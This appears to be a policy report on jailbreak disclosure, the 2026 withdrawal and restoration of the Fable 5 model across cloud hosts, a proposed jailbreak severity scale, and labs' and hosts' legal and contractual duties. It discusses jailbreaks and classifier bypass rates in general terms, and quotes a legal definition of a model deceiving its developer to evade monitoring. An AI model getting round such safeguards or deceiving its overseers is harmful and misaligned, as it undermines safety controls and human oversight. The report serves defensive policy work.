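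Most people who find jailbreaks have no way to reach a cabinet secretary. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several labs before release, yet he reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that labs dispute the severity of reports, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee to act. He identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier companies with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. The response to a report has little to do with how dangerous the jailbreak is. Amazon's warning led to a shutdown in about a day, while a university researcher who reported a more dangerous jailbreak might still be waiting for a reply.

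Anthropic has since promised that a team will watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Both measures should help outsiders report problems. Anthropic also committed to notifying the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and sharing new safeguards for testing. It did not explain in its announcement how it would alert AWS or Google, which would have to install those safeguards on the services they run.

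### Switching off every route

On Bedrock, AWS had to carry out the withdrawal. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* relayed AWS's statement that it was acting at Anthropic's request, for all users in all Regions. IsDown (2026), which copies companies' status notices, dates Anthropic's notice to 12:50 a.m. on 13 June, apparently in UTC, or 8:50 p.m. on 12 June in Washington. Pingoru (2026), a similar service, dates AWS's notice to 9:26 p.m. Washington time. The shutdowns themselves could have come somewhat earlier or later than the notices.

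The two companies did well to keep the gap to about 36 minutes on a Friday night, and it probably did no harm. A similar gap could be more serious if criminals were already using a dangerous jailbreak, since anyone cut off from Anthropic's own service could move to Bedrock until AWS acted. The lab also has to remember the companies that pass its models on to their own users. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, offered Fable through its Copilot coding assistant. It suspended the model on 12 June "following Anthropic's announcement" and apologised to users for the disruption (GitHub, 2026).

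A provider can withdraw access to a model without deleting it. AWS presumably kept Fable's weights on its systems throughout, since the model was answering requests again within a day of the order's end. This made restoration quick, but AWS still had to protect the weights while nobody could use the model.

In its notice, AWS gave customers the reason for the withdrawal and confirmed that other models, including Opus 4.8, were unaffected. But on 15 June, it closed the event on its status service in a message that also said both models remained unavailable. Closing the event was understandable because AWS had nothing left to repair, but a customer whose software watched only for the closure could have switched its assistant back to an unavailable model. Cloud providers should give withdrawals their own status, separate from "resolved".

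If the garden retailer had built its assistant on Fable, it would have lost the assistant that Friday evening unless it had a second model ready. Opus 4.8 would have worked, since it was not one of the two models the order covered. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie quoted by Bracy, advised companies to include the loss of an AI model in their plans for business disruption. Testing the substitute beforehand is important because a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another.

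The withdrawal affected customers abroad. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Customers could not have kept access by switching clouds, because Anthropic withdrew the model from every cloud.

### When each service came back

The government first allowed a partial return. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, made up of more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, since the government could vet these organisations but not the general public.

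The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to reopen its own services on 1 July and to restore access through the three big clouds "as quickly as possible". This implied that cloud customers would wait longer, but the wait was very short for some Bedrock customers.

| Service | Return of Fable 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own apps and platform | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock, US route | Working by 1 July, 2:50 a.m. in Washington |
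| Amazon Bedrock, global route and newer Mantle address | After that test; exact date unconfirmed |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Exact date unconfirmed |
| Google Cloud | Exact date unconfirmed |
| Microsoft Foundry | Exact date unconfirmed |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 July |
| Vercel's AI Gateway | 1 July |

The Bedrock time comes from Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). An engineer at the Japanese company sent Fable a request through Bedrock's US route at 3:50 p.m. Japan time and got an answer, a little over 18 days after AWS's withdrawal notice. The model was listed as active in five Regions, up from two at launch, but requests through the global route failed and the Mantle address returned an error indicating that the model did not exist. AWS's sample code from the launch used those two routes, so a customer who had copied it might have concluded that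 Fable was still unavailable.

Amazon later announced, without giving a date, that Fable was back on both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Fable's return to Google Cloud is less clearly documented. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) release notes list the arrival of Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, but have no entry in July or the first half of August for Fable's return. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described access on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry as still being restored after the controls ended. The date for Copilot comes from a GitHub post copied by traeai (2026).

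Restoring access also required a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Vercel resells access to many labs' models. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers that the model itself had not changed, but warned that the updated classifiers might block some routine coding and debugging. She advised customers to set up a fallback model.

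A 99% success rate is good, but someone who keeps trying may still get through. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic expects that the few replies that get through won't contain enough detail to help an attacker. Even so, the companies also need to notice users who keep trying, and Anthropic wanted conversations stored for this purpose.

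The first successful call on Bedrock does not show that the repair was in place there, because Classmethod's engineer asked Fable to confirm its name, which no cybersecurity classifier would block. AWS may well have installed the new classifier before reopening access, and Anthropic had good reason to insist on this. But companies coordinating a restoration should test the repair separately on each platform, using the original report, before customers regain access.

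The criterion for ending the controls was also unclear. During the dispute, the press reported that officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which security experts consider impossible with current methods. The eventual repair met a much lower standard. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but another lab couldn't tell from this what it would have to do. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, called American AI policy "still a mess" after the model returned. Constellation Research likewise saw no set process for approving or withdrawing models, and suggested that businesses consider models they can run themselves or avoid the newest ones.

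### A common scale for jailbreaks

When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic also proposed a shared way to judge jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different harmful tasks the same technique works for.
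- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort a person needs to turn it into an attack. A prompt that works first time scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily somebody could obtain the technique. One that is already online scores high.

Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from a jailbreak, while ease and discoverability measure how soon it could cause harm. Suppose a researcher using Fable on Bedrock gets the model to write working attack code for one brand of electronic door lock. Weaker models can't write this code, and a specialist would need a week to do so. The technique takes expert prompting and about 40 attempts, and the researcher has told only AWS. Three weeks later, a stranger posts a simpler version online that works with a single prompt.

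| Criterion | When AWS receives the report | After the post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | High | High |
| Breadth | Low | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | High |
| Discoverability | Low | High |

At the start, AWS should pass the report to Anthropic at once, and Anthropic should prepare a classifier for AWS to install. Withdrawing Fable from everyone would be excessive. After the post, the companies have far less time to act, although the model has not changed. Both should immediately block requests about these locks on the services they run, even if that stops some legitimate work, and search their records for people who had already used the technique.

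Combining the four judgements into one number is risky because the average can hide a serious jailbreak. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, the average in this example rises from 1.5 to 2.5, which seems reasonable. But a universal jailbreak with a huge capability gain would average only 2 if it were hard to use and known only to a few experts, the same as a harmless trick that everybody knows. The companies should therefore publish all four scores and treat a very high capability gain as urgent even when the average is modest.

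The scale might have narrowed the June dispute without ending it. Moussouris's description suggests that Amazon's technique was easy to use, so it could have scored high on ease of weaponisation. Anthropic would have scored it low on capability gain because weaker models could do the same things, and the administration would have had to explain why it disagreed. But the four criteria measure the jailbreak that has been found and don't directly measure how likely a related technique is to unlock something worse, which was the more reasonable part of the government's concern.

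Anthropic has an incentive to score jailbreaks of its own models low, and a competing host may have an incentive to score them high. An outside tester who sees the full report would be better placed to settle a disagreement, provided the companies choose the tester before an incident. For the most severe class, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, so a host would want to know how much sooner Anthropic is prepared to act.

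Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for rating the severity of software flaws, and with two later methods, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams found uses for all three because a flaw's severity alone doesn't determine how quickly a particular organisation must fix it. A jailbreak score has the same limitation, since a hospital and a garden retailer using the same model may need to respond quite differently to the same jailbreak.

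Anthropic published an early draft of the framework soon after Fable returned, and in the same document listed which cyber harms its classifiers are meant to prevent and which they are not. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that the classifiers' rules sort requests into those the model should allow, monitor or block. These categories are useful to anyone reporting a jailbreak, because getting Fable to do something Anthropic already allows is not a bypass.

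By November the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble criteria in Anthropic's draft. It is still a proposal, and an industry scale would not by itself bind the officials who can order a model's withdrawal.

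## Legal duties that stay with each company

The main AI safety laws place their duties on the company that trained the model. A contract can usually shift the work and its cost to the cloud provider, but not the duty. For example, Anthropic and AWS can agree that AWS will protect the copy of Claude's weights on Bedrock, pay for that protection and draft the report if someone steals the weights. If no report reaches the authorities, they will still pursue Anthropic. These laws require much less of the cloud provider, even though it often has the evidence the model's developer needs to comply.

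### The lab's duties in Europe

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the European market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. The duties fall on the model's provider, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Selling through a cloud service counts as placing it on the market, so Anthropic remains Claude's provider when Europeans buy it from Amazon.

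The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the provider's four extra duties. The provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect both the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model" against cyberattack. The last duty has no exception for infrastructure that belongs to someone else.

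Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't meet their obligations. It can also order them to recall a model or add safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Anthropic would need AWS to carry out a recall on Bedrock, as it did in June, but the order would go to Anthropic.

The Act does not define "undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which outside experts drafted, supplies specific deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but a lab that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. If a signatory's model contributes to an incident, even indirectly, the lab must send a first report within:

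- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the lab learns its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The lab must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

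The first report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm and the chain of events. The final one must also analyse the cause, including the prompts, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. For Fable models on Bedrock, AWS keeps that evidence for up to 30 days. Under zero data retention, AWS may have none. The Code lets a lab report to the best of its knowledge and note what is missing, so a lack of prompts would not automatically put Anthropic in breach, but it could leave the cause unexplained. Anthropic should therefore arrange in advance for AWS to preserve the relevant conversations as soon as either company suspects a serious incident.

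The Code only modestly supports Anthropic's position in the dispute over stored conversations. It lists privacy-preserving logging, user feedback and rewards for finding flaws as examples of how a lab might monitor a model after release, but it does not require anyone to keep every prompt for 30 days.

### Protecting a model on someone else's machines

The Code's security measures apply until a lab releases a model's weights for public download or securely deletes them, so they cover Claude on Bedrock. Under the Code, a lab should keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. It should limit who can enter the data centres, have the sites inspected for unauthorised people or devices, and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights. It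 should also use confidential computing "as appropriate".

Anthropic can do most of this itself on systems it controls. On Bedrock, it can't enter the account that holds the weights, and it can inspect the building only if AWS agrees. The Code lets a lab replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example because of its digital infrastructure. AWS could keep the register and inspect its own sites, and an independent auditor could check both. This is probably safer than sending inspectors from every lab through every data centre, which would put more people near the machines.

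The lab must still explain the substitution in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the lab's security measures and justify any departure from the Code's list. Saying that AWS handles a measure would be a weak justification without evidence that it does.

The report must also state which attackers the lab aims to stop, including insiders. The AI Office is therefore well placed to ask whether Anthropic counts a host's staff as insiders, which Habryka and Karnofsky argued over. Anthropic could answer in confidence, without giving thieves a list of weaknesses. The public might not see the answer, because labs may remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish.

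The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable, since few people would steal a model when they could download a better one for free, but it could matter more over time. An older Claude model could become exempt while newer ones on the same host remain subject to the commitment, so a lab should record which models its agreement with the host covers.

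### When a cloud host becomes the provider

Amazon is the provider of its Nova models, and Google of Gemini. Hosting another lab's model probably does not make either company that model's provider. The Future of Life Institute explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. AWS does more than a repository, because it runs Claude and bills for it. But Anthropic developed the model and AWS sells it under Anthropic's name, so Anthropic should still be the provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

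A host could become the provider in other ways. If Microsoft commissioned a model from OpenAI and sold it as its own, Microsoft would be the provider. A host would also become the provider if it retrained a model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model to a task) uses far less.

Under this test, a host that can't find out or estimate how much compute the lab used to train the model must use a third of 10^25 FLOP as its limit, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). If a lab used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a host that knew this could use up to 10^26 FLOP for retraining before becoming the provider. A host that couldn't find out or estimate it would reach the limit at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 30 times lower. A host that passes the limit with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk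 duties. A host planning extensive retraining should therefore ask the lab for the figure, and a lab that wants to keep it secret should understand that this could leave the host with a much lower limit.

In one case, the lab's terms can also move the duty itself. If a lab supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use there, but another company builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe anyway, the second company becomes the model's provider under the guidelines. A lab can't use this rule to pass its duties to AWS while selling Claude to Europeans, because the exclusion would be untrue.

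A host that builds Claude into its own office software, or a customer that builds it into a recruitment tool, becomes responsible for that product as an AI system. If the system is "high-risk", the company must report serious incidents under Article 73. In draft guidance on that article, the European Commission (2025) treats this duty as separate from the lab's duty under Article 55. A tool that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while a garden retailer's help assistant would not. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review (July 2026).

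### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Both apply to a "frontier developer", which the California law defines as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is ten times the European threshold. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including their affiliates, have further duties. New York originally defined a large developer by computing power but switched to a revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

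Hosting Claude does not make AWS a frontier developer under California's SB 53. Amazon might be one because of a model it trained itself, but the law requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", which most naturally means the models it trained. On that reading, Microsoft would have no duty to report an incident involving an OpenAI model on Azure, even if Microsoft ran the model and discovered the problem.

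California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident.
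- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's definition also covers weight theft only when it leads to death or injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). If a thief copied Claude's weights from an AWS machine but had not yet used them, Anthropic would have to report the theft within five days under the European Code, but probably not at all under either state's law. This is a serious weakness because the authorities can help most before anyone uses the stolen copy.

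The two states also set different deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, so customers can't use the reports to check on a lab or its host.

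California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for a company of Anthropic's size, but the laws may matter more because they can make voluntary promises about weight security enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework, which in California has to cover how it protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. If Anthropic promised a level of protection on every platform and AWS did not deliver it, California could pursue Anthropic. Vague terms such as "sophisticated insiders", already disputed online, would then become a legal problem too.

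New York law explicitly allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. For example, Anthropic could say that AWS's carelessness caused a theft. That argument might help Anthropic in a lawsuit over the damage, but it would not excuse the company for failing to report an incident it knew about.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government body. An ordinary contract with AWS does not trigger this exception. The exception could matter for Claude on classified networks, where secrecy terms might forbid a report to California.

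New York is still setting up enforcement. It opened registration for large developers on 10 November 2026, and the state's Attorney General announced an AI unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). There is no equivalent federal law, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft.

### When the host knows before the lab

All these reporting deadlines depend on what the lab knows. Suppose thieves copy Claude's weights from AWS on 1 March 2027. AWS notices strange traffic on 5 March, confirms the theft on 12 March and tells Anthropic on 15 March. If Anthropic had no earlier warning, its first report under the European Code is due on 20 March, 19 days after the theft. If AWS had shared a well-founded suspicion on 5 March, the report would have been due by 10 March.

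In April, criminals use the stolen copy in an attack that injures a hospital patient. The state laws may now apply, but Anthropic has to connect the attack to the theft, and AWS may hold the records Anthropic needs to do that. A preliminary warning from AWS could start New York's 72-hour period by giving Anthropic reasonable grounds to believe an incident had occurred. California's 15-day period might start later, when Anthropic had discovered enough to call the event an incident.

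Neither state's reporting provisions make clear whether AWS's knowledge could ever count as Anthropic's. A court might be less willing to accept that Anthropic knew nothing of a theft if Anthropic had hired AWS specifically to watch for thefts. Without a clear rule, a lab has a reason not to ask its host for early warnings, because each one may start a reporting deadline.

The December 2025 agreement on New York's law would have let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company had modified its model, according to the governor's memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The reporting provisions that IRMI reproduces omit that wording. It would not have covered a host that ran the model unchanged, which is the usual arrangement on Bedrock.

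European data protection law handles this better, because it requires a data processor that discovers a breach of personal data to tell the company it works for without undue delay. If thieves stole shoppers' conversations from AWS, AWS would legally have to tell the retailer. The AI laws contain no matching duty to tell the lab about stolen weights, and the European Code only encourages cooperation. In the version on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that working with licensees and downstream companies may involve agreeing to share information about risks. Signatories must also make it easier for those companies to report incidents, but the Code can't require a host that has signed only for its own models to report on someone else's.

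New York could narrow the gap through regulation. The amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Section 1429 allows the office in charge to consider further reporting requirements, including on sharing plans and protocols (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). The office could ask each lab how quickly its hosts must warn it and whether they have practised doing so. It is much less certain that the office could impose a duty directly on a host that is not a frontier developer.

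A host such as AWS, or a customer, could voluntarily report an incident without waiting for the lab, because California and New York both accept reports from the public. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets out the New York rule. Individual employees are in a weaker position. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who handle critical safety risks and report serious dangers, but an AWS engineer who secures Claude works for the host, so the engineer's protection under this law could depend on whether Amazon is itself a frontier developer.

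### Duties that fall directly on the host

Some rules apply to the company that owns the machines. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November summary by Morrison Foerster. Overseas data centres had previously let Chinese labs use Nvidia chips without importing them. To comply, a data centre operator has to know who is renting its computing power, and perhaps who is behind the renter.

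The new rule applies to the hardware, whichever model runs on it, whereas the June export control order restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. A host should not assume that a lab's checks on Claude users are enough, because a Chinese company could rent the chips to train its own model without involving an outside lab.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A bank that contracts out its technology remains fully responsible for complying, but European supervisors also directly oversee suppliers they consider critical. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI lab. A bank that used Claude through Bedrock therefore relied on a directly supervised operator, while one that used Claude Platform on AWS also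 relied on Anthropic, which was not on the list.

Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. They focus on whether a failure at a cloud company could disrupt the financial system, so they have less reason to check whether someone is using Claude to plan an attack. The bank itself must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the incident begins inside Bedrock, the bank may need facts from AWS to classify it.

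### Duties and deadlines

The last column assumes that the cloud host runs the model, as AWS does on Bedrock.

| Duty | Holder | Deadline | Source | Does the clock depend on news from the host? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the Commission of a model that meets the systemic-risk threshold | Lab, as provider | Two weeks at most | European Commission | No |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Lab, as provider | Continuous | Future of Life Institute | No clock, but the host does much of the work |
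| Report a disruption of critical infrastructure | Lab that has signed the Code | Two days | European Commission | Often |
| Report weight theft or another serious cybersecurity breach | Lab that has signed the Code | Five days | European Commission | Yes, if it happens on the host's systems |
| Report a death | Lab that has signed the Code | Ten days | European Commission | Sometimes |
| Report other serious harm | Lab that has signed the Code | 15 days | European Commission | Sometimes |
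| Report a critical safety incident in California | Frontier developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | AGORA | Often |
| Report a critical safety incident in New York, from 2027 | Frontier developer | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | IRMI | Often, and an early warning may start it |
| Register with New York | Large frontier developer | 1 January 2027 | EconoTimes | No |
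| Report a serious incident in a high-risk AI system | Company that provides the system, often the customer | Normally 15 days at most, once the rules apply | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Sometimes |
| Tell the customer about a breach of personal data | Data processor, here the host | Without undue delay | EU data protection law | The host itself must give the news |
| Obtain a licence for advanced chips that serve Chinese companies | Companies supplying or operating the chips, depending on the transaction | Before the activity that needs the licence | US remote access rule | No |
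| Report a major technology incident at a financial firm | The firm, as customer | Four hours from classification and 24 hours from awareness | DORA | Often |

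## Dividing liability in the contracts

Laws on security and incident reporting do little to decide who pays for a loss. When a company that uses an AI model suffers the loss, who pays depends mostly on its contracts, and published contracts leave nearly all of a large loss with the customer. Someone who has signed no contract, such as a neighbour poisoned by a shopper, has to rely on the general law of negligence and product liability.

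### The chain of contracts

Four contracts connect the parties behind the garden retailer's assistant. Anthropic has one with AWS, and the retailer has one with each of them and one with its shoppers.

Anthropic's contract with AWS is mostly secret. Some financial terms are public, including Anthropic's promise to spend at least $110 billion on AWS, but the public doesn't know who would pay if thieves copied Claude's weights from an AWS machine. Another lab, Stability AI, sells image models on Bedrock under a licence reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Under that licence, Stability isn't liable to customers or to any third party, "other than AWS", for changing or discontinuing its service. AWS has probably negotiated rights against Stability that customers don't have, and it may have done the same with Anthropic.

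The retailer's contract with AWS consists of the Customer Agreement, which AWS (2026) last updated on 1 June, and separate terms for each service. The retailer also has a contract with Anthropic, which is the seller of Claude on Bedrock even though AWS runs the model and bills the retailer.

Other labs' models on Bedrock can have a different seller. AWS sells the models from Mistral, Meta and Moonshot, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. But OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol itself, according to AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*. A buyer therefore needs to find out who sells a model as well as who runs it.

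Businesses in the middle of the chain pass the rules on to their customers. Hyland, a software company, tells customers in its *Additional AI Terms* (2026) that AWS's terms and the model sellers' terms apply to any Bedrock models it supplies. The retailer can do the same with its shoppers, but it can't pass on much of the cost, because few shoppers could pay a large claim and consumer law in many countries stops a business from excluding its liability for injuring people.

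### Usage policies and the right to suspend

Anthropic's usage policy is part of its contract with the retailer. If the retailer breaks the policy, Anthropic may suspend the retailer, refuse to defend it against a copyright claim, and require it to pay for claims that others bring against Anthropic. The retailer is also responsible for its shoppers' compliance. It must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about its identity and what it uses Claude for, which matters on Bedrock because Anthropic can't look at the traffic itself.

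The contract terms can change even if the retailer's assistant does not. Anthropic can normally change its terms with 30 days' notice, and AWS's changes can take effect as soon as it posts them. According to ConductAtlas (2026), AWS revised its service terms on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, to require customers of certain Claude models to agree to send their content to Anthropic. AWS revised the passage again in September, according to a later ConductAtlas record.

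AWS can suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably decides that the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. Almost any serious accusation could meet that threshold. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules. It can also suspend a customer for a reason unrelated to safety, if supplying the service would become materially more expensive. These terms partly settle who can order a suspension on Bedrock. The retailer has agreed that Anthropic may suspend it, although AWS would have to carry out the suspension.

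OpenAI's direct contract has been more lenient. In a May 2025 version, OpenAI agreed to ask the customer to suspend an offending end user, and to step in only if the customer didn't do so promptly. It also promised to try to keep any emergency suspension of the whole service narrow. This rule is better for a business when one of its thousands of shoppers is a criminal. According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI replaced that agreement on 1 January 2026, so a buyer should check whether the new one keeps this rule.

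Under the published terms, a company that lost business when Fable was withdrawn in June for two and a half weeks would probably have had to absorb the loss. Anthropic excludes all liability for suspending a service that it can't lawfully provide. AWS excludes liability for unavailability and for failures caused by government orders. It normally gives 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important feature, but not when it has to act sooner to comply with the law.

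Most duties to warn fall on the customer rather than the seller. If the retailer thinks someone has taken over its account, it must promptly tell Anthropic. Data protection terms cover leaks of personal data, but neither AWS's Customer Agreement nor Anthropic's Bedrock terms include a promise to tell customers about a jailbreak or stolen weights.

### Indemnities and caps

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses from specified claims. A liability cap is the most one party can owe another under a contract. Companies usually exempt their indemnities from the cap. The table compares some published terms. "IP claims" are claims that something infringes a copyright, patent or other intellectual property right.

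| Seller and product | Claims against the customer that the seller covers | Cap on the seller's other liability | Claims against the seller that the customer covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS, its own services | IP claims over the services, and over output from listed Amazon AI products | 12 months' payments for the service involved | Any claim about how the customer or its end users used the services |
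| Anthropic, Claude on Bedrock | IP claims over Claude and its output | 12 months' fees | Claims about the customer's inputs, or about use that broke Anthropic's rules |
| OpenAI, bought directly | IP claims over the services and their output | 12 months' payments | Claims about the customer's content or application, or about use that broke the agreement (2025 version) |
| Mistral, on Bedrock | IP claims over the models and their output | Four months' payments or €10,000, whichever is lower | Claims caused by the customer's application, its customised models or use that broke the terms |
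| Stability AI, on Bedrock | None | 12 months' payments or $10,000, whichever is higher | Claims about the customer's use, inputs or breaches of the terms |

The sellers' indemnities cover only intellectual property claims. If Claude copies a photographer's caption into the retailer's advertisement, Anthropic will defend the retailer and pay the judgment. It has not promised to do this if a shopper poisons someone with Claude's help and the victim sues the retailer.

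AWS offers customers more legal protection for its own models than for other companies'. It covers IP claims, without a cap, over the output of a list of Amazon products that includes its Nova models. ConductAtlas noted that AWS added three more of its own products in August. The list does not include Claude on Bedrock, which AWS classes as "Third-Party Content" and provides without a warranty. It does include Amazon's coding tool Kiro, except for the free tier, and programmers can choose Claude as the model in Kiro. The same Claude model may therefore come with AWS's indemnity in Kiro but only Anthropic's on Bedrock.

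These promises have many exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses the output indemnity if it switched off or ignored a relevant filter or safety feature, or should have known that the output was infringing. The filter exception gives customers a financial reason to leave safeguards on. AWS has a similar exception, and also requires customers to keep enough records to show that they qualify. That might be hard for a customer that left Bedrock's logging off, which is the default.

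Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining Claude with another company's technology. This exception probably doesn't cancel the indemnity on Bedrock, even though Claude always runs on AWS's technology there. If Claude reproduces a copyrighted poem, for example, the claim arises from the copying and not from AWS's servers.

The indemnities that customers give are wider. An AWS customer must cover any third party's claim concerning its own or its end users' use of the services, including "any activities under your AWS account". AWS holds the customer responsible for those activities even if an outsider carried them out without permission, unless AWS's breach of the agreement was the cause. Suppose a thief finds the retailer's key online, as Storm-2139 did with Azure customers' keys, and uses Claude to attack a hospital. If the hospital sued AWS, the retailer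 might have to pay for AWS's defence and any damages.

Anthropic asks less of its customers. They cover claims about their inputs and about use that breaks Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. These exceptions don't include ordinary carelessness. AWS customers in the European Union also don't have to cover losses that AWS caused through gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

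### Buying the same model directly

Judging by the passages ConductAtlas quotes from the direct terms, Anthropic's indemnities use the same wording whether a customer buys Claude directly or through Bedrock. The main difference is that a direct customer has one company to pursue for both the model and its hosting. A Bedrock customer would have to show which of the two failed before pursuing the company responsible.

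Anthropic's August 2025 terms for Amazon Bedrock are poorly suited to a service hosted by AWS. They closely follow a contract for a service Anthropic runs itself, and even incorporate Anthropic's own data processing addendum, although AWS normally processes the data. Cohere, a Canadian lab, has terms designed for models run by a host. These are less generous to customers but make clear whom to sue, because Cohere tells customers that the host runs the models and that Cohere isn't responsible if the host loses or discloses their data.

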